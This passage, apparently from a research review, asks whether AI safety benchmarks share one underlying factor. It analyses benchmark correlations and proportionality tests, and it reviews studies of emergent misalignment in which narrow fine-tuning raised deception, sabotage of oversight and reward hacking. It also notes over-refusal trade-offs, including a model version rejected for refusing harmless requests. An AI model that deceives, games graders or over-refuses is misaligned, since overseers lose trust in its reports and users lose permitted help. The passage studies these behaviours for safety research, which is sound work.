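Desai and colleagues found that ability benchmarks with the same label consistently correlated with one another, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Correlations within refusal, bias and safety detection (judging whether a text or request is safe) varied widely, and many were near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another. These findings held when models from before and after October 2024 were analysed separately.

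Their comparison of shared and separate traits supports this. Giving benchmarks with the same label separate traits, instead of one shared trait, raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks and 0.012 for ability benchmarks. So a single trait loses more information about safety benchmarks that share a label than about ability benchmarks that do.

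The weak agreement may arise partly because researchers use "bias" for anything from stereotypes in stories to unequal predictions about income, and these tests may not share a single property. Differences in answer format probably also lowered some correlations. Desai and colleagues reasonably don't take the weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. But if "bias" tests don't agree with one another, an evaluator can't assume that a high score on one is good evidence of how a model will do on the others, let alone of its honesty.

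Using separate traits instead of a shared one gave the largest gain, 0.062, when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark. The gain was only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. This pattern suggests two factors, but a single factor that raises scores on one kind of benchmark and lowers them on the other could also produce it. The shared-trait model can't represent such a factor because it assumes that a higher trait always improves the chance of a right answer. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when comparing them with ability tests. If they did not also reverse over-refusal, a single strictness factor would produce a large gain from separate traits.

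That explanation would be consistent with the analysis of eight benchmarks, where OR-Bench-Hard is at the far end of the refusal factor. Refitting the pair with the over-refusal scores reversed would test it. If the gain fell to about 0.02, one trait would be enough to explain both.

### Agents

The evidence for a general factor is weakest among tests of AI agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks in May 2026. The benchmarks tested whether agents carry out harmful tasks, obey malicious instructions hidden in data, or break implicit rules to reach a goal. They found no evidence that the benchmarks rank models in a similar order (Kendall's W = 0.10, p = 0.94).

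A W of 0.10 is below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings give on average. For k rankings, the average correlation between pairs is (kW − 1)/(k − 1), which here is (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.20. The benchmarks disagreed slightly more than unrelated ones usually would, though the p-value of 0.94 means that chance would produce a W this low about 6% of the time.

A sample of twelve models is small but large enough to rule out a strong common ranking. If the four benchmarks correlated at 0.54 on average, as Petrova and Burden's behaviours did, W would average about (1 + 3 × 0.54)/4 = 0.66. Assuming independent models, a value as low as 0.10 would occur well under 1% of the time.

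In the July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, parallel analysis of rank correlations retained no factor, which supports the same conclusion. The two studies aren't fully independent, because the audit also used three of Li and colleagues' four benchmarks.

Benchmarks can share a factor and still have a low W, because W measures agreement only when all the scores run in the same direction. It can miss a factor that raises some scores and lowers others. A possible example from the audit is Llama-3.1-8B, which had the safest score of 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst on R-Judge specificity, where it recognised only 4% of harmless records as safe. A weak model can look safe on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful task, while the same weakness lowers its scores on tests that require judgement. Both studies would be more informative if they distinguished refusing a harmful task from failing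 at it.

### How the results could fit together

| Study | Models | What the tests cover | Main scoring method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours under pressure | One judge model | One component, 60% of the variance |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | Refusal, over-refusal, contextual harm, truthfulness | A different scorer for most benchmarks | At least two factors |
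| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 16, in 61 configurations | Harmful requests in ten languages | One judge model | One dominant dimension |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | Seven safety concepts and four ability concepts | Several methods | Weak agreement within many safety concepts |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | Three risks from agents | Several methods | No common ranking |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Agent safety and knowledge | Several methods | No factor kept |

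The choice of tests could produce much of this pattern even if all the models had the same underlying structure. In a hypothetical case with four kinds of safety behaviour, tests of the same kind might correlate at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. In a suite of eight tests of one kind, the first component would then explain (1 + 7 × 0.7)/8 = 74% of the variance, and the first eigenvalue would be about 20 times the second. In a suite with two tests of each kind, the first component would explain (1 + 0.7 + 6 × 0.3)/8 = 44%, and the first eigenvalue would be about 3.2 times the second. A researcher using the first suite would report a single dimension and one using the second might report several, even though both analysed their data correctly.

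MultiJail resembles the first suite and the eight benchmarks resemble the second. The 37 behaviours are harder to place because they are varied but still correlate strongly. This may be partly because none of them separately measures over-refusal, whose trade-off with safety splits the metrics in other suites. Instead, the rubric gives top marks to an answer that is both safe and helpful, so a model that refuses everything loses marks on every behaviour.

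"Honesty" also means different things in the two main studies. Petrova and Burden test whether a model keeps telling the truth when a user pushes back, whereas the other study uses TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and depends more on knowledge. Honesty under pushback could easily correlate with refusing harmful requests under pressure, even if TruthfulQA scores do not. So the loading of 0.87 for honesty in one study doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal in the other.

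Shared scoring probably explains another part. Anand's results for general chat questions suggest that one judge's preferences could add about 0.07 to 0.20 to the correlation between unrelated tests. If the same were true here, 0.34 to 0.47 of the average correlation of 0.54 would remain. The scenarios also share a style and a production process, which could add more. The judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average correlation is 0.32 higher than the 0.22 typical of the agent benchmarks.

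The mix of developers may explain the difference better than the range of models does. Petrova and Burden's panel of 24 has at most four models from any company, so differences between companies dominate it. The 134 models come from a pool of 192 that includes 36 from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral, so the larger panel probably has far more variation within companies. Range doesn't explain the difference in any simple way, because a wider range normally raises correlations. The pool runs from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, yet the 134 models' scores correlate much less than those of the 24.

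A reanalysis of existing data could test this last explanation. Petrova and Burden have released their scores for every scenario, and 21 of their 24 models come from developers with at least three models in the panel. An analyst could subtract each developer's average score on each behaviour from its models' scores, then recalculate the correlations. If the average correlation stayed near 0.54, differences between companies could not be the main source of the factor. If it fell close to zero, the factor would describe which company made a model and would help little in choosing between two models from the same company.

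## Testing the causal claim by changing models

Almost all the evidence so far compares existing models. The structural claim is that outside influences, such as a developer changing a model, affect the indicators only through the factor. A good one-factor fit doesn't establish this. Suppose every developer in a panel installs a filter that adds ten points to its models' jailbreak scores and does nothing else. Adding the same number to every jailbreak score leaves the correlations with other indicators unchanged, so the one-factor model fits exactly as well as before, even though the filter acted directly on one indicator.

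The correlations do change if only some developers install a filter. In matrix A, one factor produces all four scores. If a random half of the models get a filter that raises tests 3 and 4 by one standard deviation, the correlation between those two tests rises from 0.42 to 0.54. The tetrad products become 0.39, 0.24 and 0.24, which looks like two factors. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn that a treatment can alter the factor structure in this way if it changes scores directly rather than through the factor. A one-factor result for this year's models may therefore not hold next year, once a new kind of safety training has spread.

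### Effects in proportion to loadings

Let Z be any variable outside the set of indicators, such as the kind of training a model received. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's theorem assumes the one-factor equation. It also assumes that Z tells us nothing more about the indicators once we know η. Then, for any two values z and z* of Z,

E(xᵢ | Z = z) − E(xᵢ | Z = z*) = λᵢ × [E(η | Z = z) − E(η | Z = z*)]

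where E means the average. The term in square brackets is the shift in the factor, which is the same for every indicator. That gives the earlier rule that each score's shift divided by its loading must be the same number.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Predicted shift if training raises the factor by 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
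| Invented result: test 3 stays put | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shift divided by loading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Invented result: equal gains | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shift divided by loading | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Both invented results contradict the structural claim, although a developer might easily describe the equal gains as an improvement in general alignment.

The theorem also applies when Z is a release date, a developer or a later outcome, even if Z is confounded or causes nothing. An analyst could check whether each developer's average scores differ from the overall average in proportion to the loadings. But if differences between developers produced most of the correlations, as they may have in Petrova and Burden's panel, they also produced the loadings, so some agreement is automatic, a circularity that experiments avoid.

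### A test that needs no loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer two statistical tests. The first estimates the loadings from at least three indicators and checks the shifts against those loadings. This test can wrongly reject the structural claim if the estimated loadings are inaccurate, for instance because two indicators share a judge.

The second test does not use the loadings. If all effects pass through one factor, the shift of indicator i under condition z must have the form αᵢβ_z, where α depends only on the indicator and β only on the condition. The test requires at least two indicators and three conditions, such as a control and two kinds of training. Suppose the first kind of training raises honesty by 0.45 and jailbreak resistance by 0.35, and the second raises honesty by 0.18. The second kind must then raise jailbreak resistance by 0.35 × 0.18/0.45 = 0.14. If jailbreak resistance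 rises by 0.40 instead, the claim fails.

To run the test, the analyst finds the proportional pattern that best fits the averages and measures the remaining discrepancy. If the claim is true and the sample is large, that discrepancy follows a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom, where d is the number of indicators and p is the number of conditions. The test based on loadings has (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom.

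The loading-free test can miss a violation when all the treatments bypass the factor in the same way. For example, two filters that affect only jailbreak scores produce exactly proportional shifts. Several doses of one treatment do too, if its effects grow in proportion to the dose. The treatments should therefore differ in kind, and running both tests is worthwhile.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied these tests to the life satisfaction questionnaire, which has five items. Higher scores on four were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. For the fifth, which asks whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives again, the difference was only 2%. On data from 12,135 people, the test with estimated loadings gave a statistic of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). For the loading-free test, they divided 10,362 people into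 four groups by survival and earlier exercise, and got a statistic of 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom.

Tests on samples this large can reject a claim over trivial discrepancies, but the difference between 2% and 15% or more isn't trivial. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the questionnaire useful as a summary. They say that passing many such tests, with different treatments and outcomes, would be evidence for a structural factor but not proof.

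### Running the test on language models

For language models, researchers start many training runs from one base model, each with its own random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples. They randomly assign the runs to two or more treatments and a control. The control data should have the same prompts and format as the treatment data, so that only the content of the answers differs. The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of test questions.

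The shifts must be measured in the same units as the loadings, standard deviations across the original panel of models. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 points, and jailbreak resistance has a loading of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 20 points. Raising the factor by 0.5 standard deviations should then add 4.5 points to honesty and 7 points to jailbreak resistance. A model that already scores 98 out of 100 on honesty can't gain 4.5 points, so its scores would violate proportionality even if the structural claim were true. The base model should therefore start well away from both ends of every scale.

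The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores differ between repeated runs. Suppose each score varies by 0.15 panel standard deviations, independently of the others. Six runs per condition would then give about an 80% chance of detecting that test 3 did not change while test 1 rose by 0.45. Detecting that test 3 moved only half as far as predicted would take about 20 runs per condition.

These figures assume the loadings are known exactly. A loading of 0.7 from a panel of 24 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.86, so the predicted shift in test 3 could range from 0.21 to 0.43. More training runs won't narrow that range, which is a good reason to include the loading-free test.

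### Differences between models and changes within one

The loadings describe how models differ from one another, but changes within a single model may follow a different pattern. For example, faster typists may make fewer errors than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will probably make more errors.

Honesty and refusal could be correlated across models because some developers spend more on safety than others, even if changing one of these behaviours within a single model would not change the other. Conversely, training a model on data that no developer would use in a product might cause several behaviours to change together, even though they vary separately among released models.

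No published study appears to have measured a safety factor across models and then changed one of those models to test the factor's loadings. If the change shifted each safety metric in proportion to its loading, the result would need repeating in several base models. If the shifts were not proportional, that would count against the causal claim, but the factor could still be useful for comparing released models.

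If a narrow fix improves honesty but no other safety metric, that counts against the structural claim. Training on a benchmark's own answers can easily produce the same result, though, so the researchers should first confirm the improvement on a new honesty test.

If fixing one behaviour also improves others, that doesn't establish the causal claim, because the model may just refuse more often, or its behaviours may influence one another. Comparing the sizes of the shifts can reveal mutual influence. In the earlier example of four behaviours that influence one another and have equal loadings, raising one behaviour's starting level by 1 raises that behaviour by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.417. A change in a common factor would raise all four equally.

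### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a narrow change that spreads. Training a model on one bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports misaligned answer rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1 after such training. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational did not have this effect.

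The result suggests a common cause, but a single misalignment rate can't show whether different behaviours changed in proportion to one another. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow data sets, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run for each combination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and trained matched controls on good answers.

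If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up. The averages across models and data sets were:

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift after control training |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
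| Anti-human statements | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

All eight behaviours got worse, though deception shifted ten times as much as help with weapons. The unequal shifts don't by themselves contradict the structural claim, because the factor loadings could be just as unequal.

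Domingues and colleagues did not test proportionality, but their averages allow a rough version of the loading-free test. The three conditions are the original models, harmful training and control training. Control training changed deception by −0.114, which is −0.27 times the effect of harmful training. If the effects were proportional, control training would also have changed hallucination by −0.27 times harmful training's effect of 0.254, or −0.07, but hallucination rose by 0.03. Anti-human statements would have fallen by 0.06, but the original models almost never made any, so that score could not fall that far. The hallucination result is weak evidence against proportionality because the discrepancy is small.

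Comparing two of the models gives a much larger discrepancy. In Ministral-3-14B, deception shifted by 0.641 and hallucination by 0.730. In Gemma-4-31B, deception shifted by 0.425, so with the same loadings hallucination should have shifted by about 0.48, but it shifted by 0.001.

The raw rates show the same pattern, so the choice of measure doesn't explain it. The deception averages include three data sets that the hallucination averages leave out, but Gemma's deception shift must still average at least 0.25 over the other ten. Either the training affected deception through something other than the shared factor, or the two models have different loadings. In both cases, one factor with fixed loadings can't describe the results.

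Domingues and colleagues also report that one principal component explains 77.5% of the variance in the shifts. Because they first subtracted each data set's average, this means that models that shifted unusually far on one behaviour tended to do so on the others. The result shows that some models are more susceptible than others, but it does not show that the shifts follow the loadings. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on anything. It had also not learned the trained behaviours in the two data sets where the researchers could check, so it provides no evidence about spread.

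The single misalignment rate does not capture many of these differences. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

Some training also changes only a few behaviours. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of several fields made it broadly misaligned. They also found that teaching a model to exploit flaws in the grading of coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not cause broad misalignment. If deception, sabotage and broad misalignment all depend on one factor, the measure of broad misalignment should have risen too, unless its loading is very small or the test was too insensitive. They did not report a test of proportionality.

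These experiments need controls because harmless training can have similar effects to harmful training. In *Position* (2026), models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% of the time after fine-tuning on preferences for toilet humour and the like. An earlier study found 4.0% after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. An uncontrolled difference like this could shift many scores together and look like a general factor.

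### Directions inside a model

Researchers have also looked for a common cause inside models. A model represents a text as a list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of changes to those numbers. Steering means adding or subtracting that pattern while the model runs.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different narrow data sets converged on nearly the same direction. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adding such a direction to a normal model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.

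This is stronger causal evidence than any correlation between benchmarks, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But the cause may not be a single variable. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept ten features that could each control misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training and test prompts, although misalignment varied across questions.

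These results concern overall misalignment, so they don't show whether separate safety scores move in proportion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a steering experiment with enough data for a rough check. It fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then steered the model towards honesty in two ways. It measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure.

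| Condition | Misaligned answers | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 56.3% |
| After financial training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Then steered, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Then steered, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The financial training lowered honesty by 10.1 points and raised misalignment by 40.7 points. With the first steering method, misalignment was still 24.2 points above its starting level. If a single factor moved both scores proportionally, honesty should have been 10.1 × 24.2/40.7 = 6 points below its starting level, but it was 23 points above. A curved relationship between the factor and the scores can't explain this either, because honesty above the original model's level would mean that the factor had risen, and misalignment should then be back at zero. The steering evidently affected honesty separately from whatever else the financial training had changed.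 The study used these figures to show that the honesty direction still worked after the harmful training, not to test proportionality.

Refusal may not depend on a single variable either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. The single refusal direction that *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* cites in support of its one-factor result is therefore not the only one. The dimensions may not correspond to different kinds of refusal, because all the directions in a set strengthen the same general behaviour.

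Even a single refusal direction within each model wouldn't imply a single factor across models. Every model might refuse through one direction, while one model recognises fraud better and another recognises weapons requests better. Conversely, models with many separate refusal mechanisms could still produce one factor if developers strengthen all the mechanisms together. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to steer the refusal direction and check whether refusals of each kind of harm change in proportion to that harm's loading on the factor.

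### Agents that repaired ten failures

The experiments so far mostly make models worse, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents improve small open models. The agents took on ten failures, one at a time, and for each they proposed training methods and tested them on several benchmarks. For example, the best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had not seen.

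Each run in the main experiments measured only the failure it targeted, so these experiments don't show whether fixing deception also reduces sycophancy. A side experiment shows how narrow a fix can be. Three teams of agents each optimised a small model, Phi-4-mini, on one benchmark of harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. On three refusal benchmarks that a team had not optimised, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

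Across existing models, by contrast, HarmBench and StrongREJECT both correlated strongly with Ai2's safety dimension. A structural factor would raise both scores by similar amounts, but the agents' gains on one benchmark barely carried over to the other, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model that improves on one will improve on both. The agents were probably exploiting quirks of a single test, though, so the experiment is better evidence about benchmark scores than about whether different safety behaviours share a cause.

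In two further runs, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, the agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. All ten improved, but this isn't evidence of spread, because the agents were targeting them all. The runs do allow another rough test of proportionality, with three conditions. These are the untrained 32-billion-parameter model and two trained versions of it for which Chen and colleagues give detailed results. One is the best version that passed their checks, and the other is a higher-scoring version that they rejected for refusing too many harmless requests.

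| Behaviour | Gap closed, accepted version | Gap closed, rejected version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uplift | 9.4% | 43.2% | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% | 4.3 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% | 3.9 |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% | 2.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 14.2% | 30.2% | 2.1 |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% | 2.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% | 1.7 |
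| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% | 1.4 |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% | 0.8 |

If both versions had changed only one factor, the ratio would be the same in every row, whatever the loadings, but it ranges from 0.8 to 4.6. Chen and colleagues did not run this test. Each version is a single training run, picked from hundreds for its high score, and a few of the differences could be noise. Still, a ceiling can't explain why child safety gained least from the switch, since more than two-thirds of its gap remained. The extra refusals may have helped with some behaviours much more than others.

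A proper test would take fairly little compute. Three of the ten original failures (sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking) were studied in the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Researchers could repeat the best method for each failure with ten seeds, add ten control runs, and score every resulting model on all three failures. With three indicators and four conditions, the loading-free test would have 4 degrees of freedom. At about half an hour per run, the 40 training runs would take about 20 hours on one graphics processor.
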